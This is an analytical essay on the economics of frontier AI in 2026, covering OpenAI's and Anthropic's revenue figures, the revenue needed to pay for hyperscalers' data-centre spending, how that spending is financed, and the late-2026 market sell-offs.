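In late September, news organisations reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was close to $70 billion, but in October the company told investors that the September figure was almost $50 billion. The higher figure came mainly from an attempt to compare OpenAI directly with Anthropic, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Reuters' *OpenAI's Sep annualised revenue nears $50 billion, below earlier estimate* (2026).

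Anthropic and OpenAI count sales through cloud providers differently. Anthropic reports gross revenue, so if a customer pays Amazon $100 to use Claude, it counts the whole $100 as revenue and books Amazon's cut, about $16 on average, as a cost. OpenAI leaves such sales out of its headline figure or counts only its own share of them, which is closer to net revenue. Investors estimated that OpenAI would report about $40 billion for August under Anthropic's method. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that OpenAI then told them its revenue had grown by 70%, and they applied this growth to the $40 billion to get $68 billion.

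The $70 billion was an estimate of gross revenue that people repeated as if it were OpenAI's own figure. Only the $50 billion figure is usable for tracking OpenAI over time, because the later figures follow the same method.

Neither number is ideal for comparing the two companies. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Removing 16% of that half lowers its annualised revenue at the end of September from $71 billion to about $65 billion, still well above OpenAI's $50 billion. Using the gross estimate for OpenAI instead gives $68 billion, nearly level with Anthropic's unadjusted $71 billion. Both calculations can be right only if OpenAI's partners keep a much larger share of what they sell than Anthropic's do. Outsiders can't check that until OpenAI publishes its prospectus.

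### One company's stall

In early December The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's growth had stopped (Hindustan Times, 2026). People familiar with the matter put annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. This was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook for the quarter, which implies an outlook of about $62 billion. Neither consumers nor businesses had increased their spending as much as the company expected.

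The stall will hardly show in the revenue OpenAI books this year. If revenue stays flat at an annualised $50 billion, OpenAI will book $12.5 billion a quarter, 25% more than in the third quarter and slightly less than the $13 billion it expected for the fourth. Its 2027 forecast of $105 billion will be much harder to meet. If OpenAI starts that year at an annualised $50 billion, its revenue will have to grow by about 12% a month throughout the year to reach the forecast.

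Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October alone, and a general fall in demand for AI would probably have hurt Anthropic as well as OpenAI. If OpenAI's annualised revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout that month, the two companies' combined total rose from about $121 billion to $131 billion, and OpenAI's share fell from 41% to 38%. These totals don't show how many customers switched, but switching is easy. Sacra notes that companies often use both developers' models and move work between them as new releases come out.

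The two companies' combined revenue matters more to the funding of frontier AI as a whole than either company's alone. It rose 75% ($7.8 billion) from the first quarter to the second and 48% ($8.7 billion) from the second to the third, using each company's own method of counting. Percentage growth is slowing, as it nearly always does from a small base, but there was no sign of a shortage of paying customers up to September. Anthropic has not published a figure for November, so the evidence that demand held up while OpenAI stalled covers only one of the two months.

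### Do sales follow model quality?

GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 offer a rough test, because the same company released both within three months. Users liked GPT-6, which OpenAI released in September, and the Journal reports that sales surged. GPT-6.2 came out in November to a much cooler response, and the Journal's sources largely blame that model for the stall.

The timing doesn't fit that explanation very well. GPT-6.2 was on sale for only part of November, and it reached ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode a week after its launch, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). It can't have caused a flat October. October was more likely flat because OpenAI had pulled GPT-6.1 Astra over safety and so had no new flagship to sell, while Anthropic had just released Claude Opus 5.5. Some users also called GPT-6's summaries horrendous and wanted to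 keep GPT-5.6.

Higher benchmark scores were not enough to raise sales either. GPT-6.2 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index and beat GPT-6 on OpenAI's chosen test of professional work, but revenue did not rise in the weeks after launch.

Lower prices may account for part of the stall. By OpenAI's figures, a metered customer who gives GPT-6.2 Astra the same tasks as before may pay less than a third as much, so OpenAI's revenue from that customer falls unless the customer finds more than three times as much work for the model. Businesses take time to find new uses, so a better and cheaper model can reduce revenue for a few months even if customers are happy with it. On a smaller scale, Anthropic estimated that its own price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters.

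Anthropic's revenue growth over the year is consistent with sales depending on how its models compare with rivals'. Mowshowitz attributes the company's slow third quarter partly to people disliking Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5 while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by only about $6 billion in August and September together, then by $10 billion in October, the first full month Opus 5.5 was available. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that people use AI less in the summer, which would produce the same pattern.

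An earlier case at OpenAI concerns users instead of revenue. ChatGPT missed its target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025. The Decoder reports a claim that GPT-5 was to blame and that the "warmer" GPT-5.1 and 5.2 restored growth, though GPT-5 led the capability index when it came out. In all these cases, people seem to have responded to how much they liked a model compared with the alternatives, which benchmarks measure poorly. But there are few cases, and most of the explanations come from insiders or commentators after the fact.

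Customers sometimes leave for reasons unrelated to the model. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which sells contract-review software, moved much of its model spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

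## How much revenue the data-centre build-out needs

OpenAI and Anthropic had a combined annualised revenue of roughly $131 billion at the end of October 2026. Four of the companies building data centres for AI, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, are on course for roughly $700 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and close to $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*. Annual revenue and capital expenditure aren't directly comparable, because a data centre bought this year can earn money for several years.

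### From spending to required revenue

Suppose a company spends K on equipment that will earn money for n years, and wants a yearly return of r. The equipment then has to bring in the same yearly payment as a loan of K at interest rate r, repaid over n years:

yearly charge = K·r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Customers also have to cover running costs, such as electricity and staff. If a share m of revenue is left after those costs, then:

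required revenue = yearly charge / m

To recover $700 billion spent on equipment that lasts five years, and earn a 10% return, companies need about $185 billion a year after running costs. If they spend $700 billion every year, they will eventually have five years' worth of equipment in service and need about $920 billion a year. If 60% of revenue is left after running costs, they need revenue of about $1.5 trillion a year.

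Only payments from final customers count towards the revenue the build-out needs. If a law firm pays Anthropic $100 and Anthropic pays Amazon $50 of it for computing, the total is $100, not $150.

Revenue could fall short of $1.5 trillion a year without giving owners a reason to switch off their chips. At about $1.2 trillion a year, investors would get their money back but earn no return. Once the equipment is paid for, its owners do better to keep it running as long as revenue covers the running costs, about $600 billion a year in this example.

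The first $700 billion is a rough figure for AI spending. The Federal Reserve (2026) warns that hyperscalers' capital expenditure includes spending unrelated to AI, and that these companies lease a growing share of their capacity.

Only two of the four companies, Microsoft and Amazon, disclose their AI revenue. The Business Times puts their combined figure at $60 billion to $70 billion a year, against about $400 billion of capital spending in 2026. The formula implies that this one year of spending requires about $176 billion of revenue a year for five years. The two companies' AI revenue would have to grow about 2.7-fold to pay for 2026 alone, without counting the cost of anything they bought earlier. Some of this shortfall is normal during a fast expansion, because much of the equipment bought in 2026 has hardly begun to produce revenue.

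### How fast AI chips lose value

The required revenue depends a lot on how long the equipment keeps earning. The table assumes a 10% return and running costs of 40% of revenue.

| Useful life | Yearly charge on $700 billion | Revenue needed if spending stays at $700 billion a year | Revenue needed to keep $3.5 trillion of equipment in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $281 billion | $1.4 trillion | $2.3 trillion |
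| 5 years | $185 billion | $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| 8 years | $131 billion | $1.7 trillion | $1.1 trillion |

If spending is steady, the total hardly changes with chip life and is slightly lower for short-lived chips. This is because companies that replace their chips every three years have only three years' worth of purchases in service, so they have less capacity to sell. The last column holds capacity constant, which makes the comparison fairer. On that basis, a three-year life requires about twice as much revenue as an eight-year life.

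Estimates of useful life vary widely. PricewaterhouseCoopers expects owners to replace data-centre hardware every four to six years, according to The Business Times' *Global data centre spending to reach US$31.6 trillion by 2050*. A Google architect put the service life of a data-centre chip at only one to three years, as Tom's Hardware's *AI data center investment projected to hit $32 trillion by 2050* reports. The investor Tomasz Tunguz notes that most hyperscalers spread the cost over five years in their accounts, while Nvidia aims to release a new chip design every year. In his example, $431 billion of spending at 5% interest needs $180 billion of yearly revenue with five-year chips and $276 billion with three-year chips. (The formula above gives slightly less, because it charges interest only on the part not yet repaid.)

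Part of the disagreement is over what a chip's "life" means. A chip can still work but earn very little because a newer one does the same job more cheaply. Chips' performance per dollar is rising by about 49% a year, so an owner of old chips who has to match the price of computing on new ones earns about a third less from them each year. If earnings fell at that rate, $700 billion of equipment would have to earn $328 billion after running costs in its first year and $67 billion in its fifth to return 10% a year over five years, with nearly two-thirds of the five-year total coming in the first two years. If earnings were steady, the equipment would have to earn $185 billion a year.

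This makes delays very expensive. If chips sit in storage for two years and still go out of date on schedule, they have to bring in $341 billion a year over the remaining three years. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warned in November 2025 that his company might end up with chips it couldn't plug in for lack of power.

Old chips have held their value better than this while computing power has been scarce. Anthropic's costs rose in the third quarter because short-term capacity was expensive. But high prices during a shortage are poor evidence of what chips will earn once the data centres now under construction open.

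### Where the published trillions come from

Goldman Sachs notes that market estimates of total investment over the next five years range from $4 trillion to $8 trillion. For that range, the formula gives a required revenue of $1.8 trillion to $3.5 trillion a year, assuming equipment lasts five years. Published estimates of required revenue vary at least as much, for similar reasons.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026), which Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, presented at the Brookings Institution in September. It puts the cost of a 200-megawatt AI campus at $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for power infrastructure. Van Nieuwerburgh expects the United States to complete 183 gigawatts of new capacity by 2032. That capacity, plus work on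 later projects, would cost $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032, or 3.6% of GDP a year.

This leaves out some of what developers have announced. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* reports that the model assumes developers never complete another 227 gigawatts, 43% of the total considered.

Van Nieuwerburgh put the revenue needed at about $3.7 trillion a year. He updated the model in October, and EconoTimes' *Model Puts Mature Revenue Need at $3.55 Trillion for U.S. AI Capacity* reports nearly $9 trillion of investment, 188 gigawatts in operation and required revenue of $3.55 trillion a year. The model assumes a 10% return, a six-year life for computing equipment and 50% of revenue left after operating costs. The simple formula gives a similar figure, about $3.5 trillion, if two-thirds of the $9 trillion lasts six years and the rest lasts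 20 years (a guess).

Changing one assumption shifts the result by trillions of dollars. The model gives $5.7 trillion if equipment has a three-year life, and $5.38 trillion if the margin is one-third.

*The AI bubble*, in The Week, says AI companies need $3.5 trillion by 2032. This appears to be the October figure of $3.55 trillion, rounded. But that figure is what the equipment has to earn each year once it is in full operation, and a campus that opens in 2032 could reach full operation later. The article also equates the sum to 9% of American GDP, which makes it look harder to earn than it is, because American data centres serve customers worldwide.

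The required revenue of $3.55 trillion a year is about $19 billion for each gigawatt, while OpenAI's annualised revenue in 2025 was a little over $10 billion per gigawatt by its own figures. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in $131 billion, and revenue would have to grow about 70% a year from there to reach $3.55 trillion by the end of 2032. Van Nieuwerburgh had calculated 80%, starting from $100 billion, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. Both growth rates are too high to the extent that other companies, such as Google, also earn money from AI.

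The consultancy Bain estimates a higher figure of $6 trillion a year by 2031. Rai, in *Global AI industry needs to earn $6 trillion to justify data centres*, reports that Bain expects worldwide spending on AI infrastructure to reach as much as $1.5 trillion a year by then. Bain assumes that capital spending will be about a quarter of revenue, as it is for cloud providers, rather than calculating a return, according to The National's *Just how big is $6 trillion?* (2026). For a 10% return on equipment that lasts five years, that ratio implies that only a third of revenue is left after running costs. If 60% were left, the same spending would need $3.3 trillion a year in revenue.

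A year earlier, Bain had estimated that the build-out would need only $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030, because it then expected investment of about $500 billion a year (Tom's Hardware, *AI buildouts need $2 trillion in annual revenue to sustain growth*). The required revenue tripled because the expected spending did. If companies cancel data centres, the revenue they need falls too, although they still have to pay for what they have already built.

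The Business Times gives a lower figure, $2.5 trillion a year to cover current and planned spending, and attributes it only to "some estimates". The formula gives about the same figure if spending is $1.1 trillion a year, the amount PricewaterhouseCoopers forecasts for worldwide data-centre spending in 2030. The figure is plausible, but nobody can check the assumptions behind it.

| Estimate | Yearly revenue needed | Investment it pays for | Main assumption |
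|---|---|---|---|
| Van Nieuwerburgh, October 2026 | $3.55 trillion | Nearly $9 trillion in the US, 2025 to 2032 | 10% return, 50% margin, six-year equipment |
| Bain, September 2026 | $6 trillion | $1.5 trillion a year worldwide by 2031 | Capital spending is a quarter of revenue |
| Unattributed, October 2026 | $2.5 trillion | "Current and planned" spending | Not stated |

Ordinary subscriptions could not pay for the build-out. PIMCO's *The economics of AI scale* gives a hypothetical example in which 4.9 billion users, more than half of humanity, bring in $20 a month each, or $1.2 trillion a year. Bain thinks that existing services, including advertising and coding assistants, could earn $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion, and that the other $4.2 trillion or more would have to come from robots, drug discovery and other products that barely exist yet.

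Revenue also has to arrive within the chips' useful life. SiliconANGLE's *AI factories face a long payback period but trillions in upside* (2025) is fairly optimistic about the 2030s, but it forecasts nearly $4 trillion of spending by 2030 against just under $2 trillion of revenue, with break-even on an annualised basis only in 2032. A chip bought in 2026 with a five-year life would need replacing in 2031, a year before that.

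### What businesses have got from AI so far

*Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) found that the share of American businesses using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on answers to the same Census Bureau question throughout. The Week reported a larger rise, from 13% to about 25% in the year to October 2026, which probably overstates the change.

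Companies can use AI more without profiting more from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. The Week reports a Bank of England estimate that companies adopting AI have become only 0.5% more productive over three years.

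Software is AI companies' largest market, and the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found the same gap there. In results that MIT Sloan published in September 2026, AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. A simple calculation shows how this can happen. If writing code is 36% of the work of releasing a program, making it 2.8 times faster lets a team release only 30% more programs, because deciding what to build, testing it and finding people who want it still take as long as before.

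These results can be consistent with Anthropic's revenue growing 14-fold in a year, because revenue is the number of paying customers multiplied by what each one spends, and adoption surveys measure only the number of customers. A company that moves 100 programmers from a $20 monthly subscription to agents costing $2,000 a month spends 100 times as much, but a survey still counts it as one company that uses AI. Surveys also count small and large companies equally. If Anthropic's customer numbers had only doubled, like The Week's adoption figure, average spending per customer would have had to rise sevenfold.

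AI companies also charge by usage, so a software company that produces 180% more code pays for all the tokens, whether or not anyone downloads the program. Spending can therefore far exceed the benefit for a while, but finance departments will eventually ask what they got for the money. Some customers may go out of business before then. Anthropic has disclosed that a significant portion of its customers are AI start-ups that depend on venture funding, so part of its revenue comes from investors in AI rather than from the banks, shops and hospitals that eventually have to pay for the build-out.

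If every American business used AI, there would be only four times as many adopters as now. Getting from $131 billion to $3.55 trillion takes a 27-fold increase, so spending per business would still have to rise about sevenfold.

Major new technologies normally raise productivity slowly. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that many of the productivity gains of the 1990s came from technology that businesses had bought in the 1970s and 1980s. This is a good reason not to write AI off because one survey finds no gains. But a company whose chips last five years would have to replace them two or three times while waiting 15 years for the benefits.

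### How much paid work AI would have to do

People who expect the investment to pay off answer that the revenue needed should be compared with total wages, which are far larger than software budgets. If AI can do a large share of the work that people are now paid to do, employers could spend on AI some of what they now spend on wages. World output is very roughly $120 trillion a year. If half of it goes to workers, total pay is about $60 trillion, and the sums above are between 2.5% and 10% of that.

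AI would have to do a larger share of the work than that, because customers will want to pay less than the wage they save:

share of paid work done by AI = required revenue / (total pay × AI's price as a share of the wage)

| Revenue needed | Share of world pay | Share of work if AI charges half the wage | Share of work if AI charges a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 trillion | 2.5% | 5% | 13% |
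| $3.55 trillion | 6% | 12% | 30% |
| $6 trillion | 10% | 20% | 50% |

The bullish case seems possible if AI's work is priced at half the human wage, since AI would then need to do about an eighth of the world's paid work to earn $3.55 trillion. At a tenth of the wage, it would need to do 59% of that work to earn the same amount, and all of it to earn $6 trillion. If the money came only from American employers, $3.5 trillion would be about 18% of their wage bill in 2032, assuming that pay stays at half of GDP.

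The table leaves out work that nobody pays for today. If a legal review costs $50 instead of $500, people will order reviews they would not have bought before, so AI companies could earn the revenue while replacing fewer workers. David Crawford, the lead author of Bain's report, thinks that sustaining the build-out would take an extra percentage point or so of world economic growth each year. World output is $120 trillion, so an extra point would add about $1.2 trillion each year, and annual output would be about $6 trillion higher after five years. AI companies would not collect all of that increase.

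Current systems are far from doing half of all paid work. In July, the best one completed only about a sixth of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. But keeping prices high may be harder than making the systems good enough. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure of performance with a ceiling, such as the share of invoices processed correctly, models trained on a fixed budget eventually catch up with models trained on ever-larger budgets. Customers who only need that work done can then switch to a cheap model, and its price falls towards the cost of running it. Data centres would still earn something from running cheap models, but not the margins that these estimates assume. To keep prices near half the wage, AI companies need a lot of work, such as research or very long engineering projects, where customers will still pay extra for a better model.

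## Who pays for the build-out and what could make them stop

Data centres need funding until customers' payments cover their cost. Until recently, the hyperscalers paid for most of them out of profits from cloud services, advertising and software. In 2026 those profits were no longer enough, and the largest builders turned to lenders, new shareholders and even their own suppliers.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

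From January to September 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle generated $542.9 billion of cash from operations, 29% more than a year earlier. Their capital expenditure doubled to $556.9 billion, so their combined free cash flow went from a surplus of $143.5 billion to a deficit of $14 billion. Financial Express (2026), which takes these figures from a Reuters analysis, adds that the five had not spent more than they generated since 2011.

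The deficit appeared late in the period. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a deficit of $31.8 billion in the companies' most recent quarter, so they must have had a surplus of roughly $18 billion in the first half of the year.

The companies found some of the money by buying back fewer of their own shares, which is one way they return cash to shareholders. The five cut their buybacks by 83%, from $81.8 billion to $13.6 billion. That saved $68 billion, equal to 43% of the fall in free cash flow. They can't save that much again, because only $13.6 billion is left to cut.

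Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta have also borrowed about $214 billion in 2026, up from $83 billion in 2025, according to The Week. This is much more than the five companies' shortfall up to September, which was about $65 billion after dividends and buybacks. Some of the borrowing presumably replaced old debt or raised money early for 2027.

On a rough projection, the five could keep building at today's pace or a little faster without outside money, but they could not come close to doubling their spending again. They are on course for about $810 billion of capital expenditure in 2026 and perhaps $725 billion of cash flow. If their cash flow grows by another 29%, they will have about $935 billion in 2027, enough to raise capital expenditure by 15% before paying any dividends. The research firm TrendForce expects a 60% rise at nine large cloud companies, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler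 capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If the five matched that, they would need about $360 billion from outside.

### Where the outside money comes from

A bond is a loan that a company divides into pieces and sells to investors, who can trade them. Large, profitable companies can usually sell bonds at fairly low interest rates because their whole business backs the debt. Private credit is money that funds lend directly to a borrower on privately negotiated terms, so outsiders know less about it.

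Some data centres belong to special-purpose companies, which own a single project and borrow against it. A technology company signs a long lease, and its rent repays the loan. The 200-megawatt campus that Van Nieuwerburgh describes costs $8.2 billion. If lenders provide $6.6 billion of this and the owners provide the rest, a one-fifth fall in the site's value wipes out the owners' stake, and the lenders bear any further loss. The technology company doesn't have to raise the $8.2 billion, but it still owes the rent, so its reported borrowing can understate what it has promised to pay. This is partly why the Federal Reserve's warning that hyperscalers lease a growing share of their capacity matters.

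Neoclouds, specialist companies that rent out data centres for AI, depend most on debt. CoreWeave owed about $47 billion at the end of September, according to *Hyperscaler-Aktien im Nachthandel* (2026), and expects revenue of a little over $13 billion this year. At an interest rate of 9%, it would pay $4.2 billion a year in interest, nearly a third of that revenue.

Companies can also sell new shares. They never have to repay the buyers, but existing shareholders then own less of the company. Meta plans to raise about $97.5 billion this way. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ* puts the amount at $95 billion and reports that the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom are supporting the sale. Alphabet planned to sell $85 billion of securities.

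### Suppliers that pay their customers

When a supplier invests in a customer that then buys its products, the supplier's money comes back to it as revenue. Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends it all on chips that cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker has in effect swapped those chips for shares, but it reports $10 billion in sales, which people could mistake for independent demand. The shares may be an excellent investment if the AI company succeeds. If it fails, the chipmaker loses their value and a large customer at the same time.

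OpenAI is part of a longer loop of this kind. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI, OpenAI rents computing capacity from Microsoft, and Microsoft buys chips from Nvidia. Microsoft also owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft earned $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue.

OpenAI's accounts show that its revenue that quarter covered about 48% of its costs of roughly $20.9 billion. If the same split applies to its payments to Microsoft, customers funded about $4.8 billion of them and OpenAI's investors funded about $5.2 billion. The amount from investors is less than 6% of Microsoft's revenue, and only some of those investors are suppliers.

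Oracle is much more exposed. Its contract with OpenAI is worth about $300 billion, nearly half of the $664 billion its customers have agreed to pay it in future.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, estimates that more than half of the money invested in AI companies from 2021 to 2025 came from other AI companies, The Week reports. The estimate doesn't show how much of that money came back to the investors as orders.

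Anthropic gets almost half of its revenue from Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft. This is probably less circular than it sounds, because many of the final buyers on their cloud marketplaces are unrelated businesses.

### The five largest builders compared

The companies differ a lot in how much outside money they need. The spending plans below come from International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026), and the cash flow figures from Finance.ua and, for Oracle, IT-Online.

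| Company | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 | Free cash flow, latest quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $170–190 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% (Azure) |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | More than 100% |
| Amazon | About $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | No public cloud business |
| Oracle | $90–95 billion (year to May 2027) | −$5.4 billion | 121% (cloud infrastructure) |

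Alphabet spent $132 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and ran a deficit of $4.8 billion, which it could have avoided by spending about 4% less. Amazon would have had to cut its spending of $175.7 billion by about a third to do the same. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, nevertheless said that the company's capital expenditure would rise significantly in 2027 (Mediafax, 2026).

Oracle has the smallest business of the five to borrow against. It owed $125 billion at the end of August, and its free cash flow was −$23.7 billion in the year to May 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Oracle Forecasts $30B Cash Flow By FY29, Helping Calm AI Capex Concerns*. On 28 October it promised to raise at most $20 billion more for AI before mid-2030, half in debt and half in shares. It expects capital expenditure to peak in this financial year and the next, and free cash flow to turn positive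 in early 2028.

The promise is less strict than it sounds, because Oracle expects suppliers to finance some purchases and customers to pay early or bring their own hardware, according to CNA's *Oracle eases AI spending worries with plan to turn cash flow positive*. These arrangements reduce what Oracle has to raise, but others must then provide the money. If OpenAI pays early, for example, much of the money will come from its investors.

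### How investors can slow the spending

If its share price falls 20%, a company selling new shares has to issue 25% more of them to raise the same amount. Meta's shares lost nearly a fifth of their value in the month to 20 November, according to *Alphabet Aktie, Amazon Aktie, Microsoft Aktie* (2026). That fall made Meta's planned sale more costly for existing shareholders.

Lenders have more power than shareholders because a borrower has to pay them on schedule. *Wall Street sees AI bubble coming* (The Straits Times, December 2025) made this point about Oracle. Lenders can charge more interest, lend for shorter periods, limit further borrowing or refuse to fund a data centre that has no tenant.

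The price of insurance against default gives a rough idea of how worried they are. In late October, insuring Oracle's debt for five years cost 2.87% of the insured amount each year. Approximately:

yearly cost of insurance = yearly chance of default × share of the debt lost in a default

Under the common assumption that lenders would lose 60% of their money in a default, this implies a 4.8% chance of default each year and about 22% over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because sellers of this insurance charge extra for taking the risk.

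Rating agencies, which grade companies on how likely they are to repay, can restrict borrowing too. A downgrade raises a company's interest rate and leaves it with fewer possible lenders, because many insurers and pension funds may only buy bonds above a certain grade. S&P Global Ratings expects capital expenditure at the five companies and SpaceX to exceed $1.3 trillion in 2027, according to Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). S&P doesn't expect their free cash flow to recover until 2029, which would leave them dependent on the support of lenders and shareholders for several years.

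Interest rates on US government debt set a floor for what companies pay to borrow. *Nasdaq Composite Today* (Duprey, 2026) reports that these rates were above 5% in early December. Higher rates only slightly raise the payments on new chips. If the rate on a five-year loan rises from 5% to 6%, the yearly payment increases by only about 3%, because most of it repays the principal. On a 20-year loan for a building, the increase is about 9%. Higher rates do more harm to companies that have a lot of old debt to refinance. If Oracle had to refinance all its debt at a rate one percentage point higher, it would pay an extra $1.25 billion a year.

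### The sell-offs of late 2026

In October, investors began to punish companies for spending they had previously rewarded. The technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell more than 5% that month. Alphabet's shares fell more than 12% on 29 October, their worst day since the company went public in 2004, according to TechCentral.ie's *Wall Street jitters deepen on doubts over AI spending*. Oracle's shares had risen about 11% the day before on its promise to limit outside financing.

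The contrast suggests that investors wanted restraint, but Alphabet had also disappointed them in search, its main business. Search revenue grew by 12%, less than the 14.7% analysts had expected, and some investors feared that AI was beginning to hurt search advertising.

In Bank of America's survey of fund managers from 6 to 12 November, 52% expected at least one AI hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months, up from 30% in October, according to Globes' *לראשונה זה 20 שנה*. The share who thought companies were investing too much exceeded the share who thought they were investing too little by a record 38 percentage points. Asked about the biggest tail risk to markets, 34% named an AI bubble and 31% named debt trouble at a hyperscaler.

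CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that the 169 respondents managed $461 billion. Their forecast is useful because people like them supply the money, but it may partly reflect what they want to happen, since only 16% wanted companies to raise capital expenditure. Even so, respondents holding more technology shares than usual still outnumbered those holding fewer. Mint's *AI boom euphoria fades* adds that only 3% expected a recession, and that Morgan Stanley's strategists thought the AI spending boom could make 2027 a good year to take risks.

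Stocks sold off again on 4 December, after the report that OpenAI's revenue had stalled. *KI-Beben an der Wall Street* (2026) gives the day's closing changes.

| Company | Change in share price, 4 December |
|---|---|
| CoreWeave | −12.2% |
| Oracle | −9.4% |
| AMD | −8.0% |
| Broadcom | −7.8% |
| Nvidia | −7.8% |
| Microsoft | −3.7% |
| Alphabet | −2.2% |
| Amazon | −1.7% |
| Meta | −0.3% |
| Anthropic | +4.1% |

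The companies that depend most on OpenAI as a customer fell the most, Meta hardly moved, and OpenAI's main rival rose. Investors seem to have doubted OpenAI more than AI in general. But the chipmakers' losses suggest that investors also expected fewer orders overall, since Anthropic would still need chips to serve any customers it took from OpenAI. Nvidia also had problems of its own that day, including a delayed quarterly filing. NDTV Profit's *Is AI Boom Hitting A Wall?* warns that one customer's slower growth doesn't automatically reduce orders across the industry.

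Analysts gave a similar explanation for the earlier falls. In Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*, Kyle Rodda of the trading company Capital.com says investors feared weak AI revenue would make companies invest less. A sell-off caused by that fear could help reduce investment, because lower share prices make raising money more expensive.

### Has anyone cut spending?

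By early December, none of the five had announced a large cut. Microsoft came closest when it trimmed its 2026 forecast from about $190 billion. It did so before Bank of America's November survey, so the fund managers were presumably expecting a bigger cut. Oracle has said its capital expenditure will fall, but not until the financial year that starts in June 2028. Meta, Alphabet and Amazon raised their forecasts during 2026, and TrendForce raised its forecast for growth in 2027 from 50% to 60%.

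The builders have good reasons to continue. Amazon's cloud division keeps 38.7% of its revenue as operating profit and has more than $578 billion of signed orders, according to TradingPedia's *Amazon Scales AI Spend to Protect AWS Margins* (2026). *Smaller AI Spending Forecasts, Sold-Out Computing Power* (Thoelcke, 2026) reports that CoreWeave has sold nearly all its capacity through 2027 and that its prices for older chips rose 30% to 50% in a quarter. Oracle had 97.9% of its AI chips in use and charged 20% more when customers renewed.

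Signed orders only bring in revenue if the customers can pay, though. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon come to $110 billion, which would be 19% of Amazon's orders if Amazon counts them all. Anthropic has just raised enough money to make these payments fairly safe for now. Oracle's dependence on OpenAI is a bigger concern, especially if OpenAI's revenue stays flat.

The outlook was more hopeful among large businesses that buy AI services. PYMNTS surveyed technology executives at 180 American companies with at least $1 billion in revenue. None planned to cut its AI budget, and 73% expected to increase it over the next year. The survey ran from May to July, before the sell-offs, and didn't measure whether the increases would be large enough to pay for the data centres.

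A lower forecast need not mean that spending falls. Stephanie Link, an investor at Hightower, said in November that companies might spend $3 trillion to $4 trillion on data centres by 2030, instead of the $7 trillion she had expected. Over four years, that is $750 billion to $1 trillion a year. TrendForce's nine companies are spending $957 billion in 2026, so Link's forecast could come true if the industry kept its spending at that level.

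## How a shortage of money would reach research computing

A cut in data-centre spending would probably take a year or more to reduce the compute available for AI research. AI companies order compute long before they use it, and many of their contracts require them to pay even if they don't use it. Companies short of money would therefore cut their orders for later years before they took chips away from researchers.

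### Ordering compute before the revenue exists

Anthropic usually books its compute 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. To see what can go wrong, suppose a company with $50 billion of revenue expects $150 billion in two years and books compute to match. The compute will cost $90 billion a year, a third for serving customers and two-thirds for research, and other costs will be $30 billion. But revenue reaches only $75 billion.

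| Two years later | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $150 billion | $75 billion |
| Compute bill | $90 billion | $90 billion |
| Other costs | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Profit or loss | +$30 billion | −$45 billion |
| Compute needed to serve customers | $30 billion | $15 billion |
| Compute left for research | $60 billion | $75 billion |

Revenue has grown by half, yet the company is losing $45 billion a year. It has more chips for research than it planned because it has fewer customers to serve. With $132 billion in reserve, as Anthropic had at the end of September, it could sustain these losses for almost three years. The cut comes in the next round of orders, because at the same ratio of compute to revenue, $75 billion of revenue supports only $45 billion of compute a year, half of what the company has now.

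Booking too little compute is a smaller mistake than booking too much. A company that underestimates demand loses some customers and has to rent chips at short notice, as happened to Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The higher price of short-term compute contributed to a quarterly loss but didn't endanger the company.

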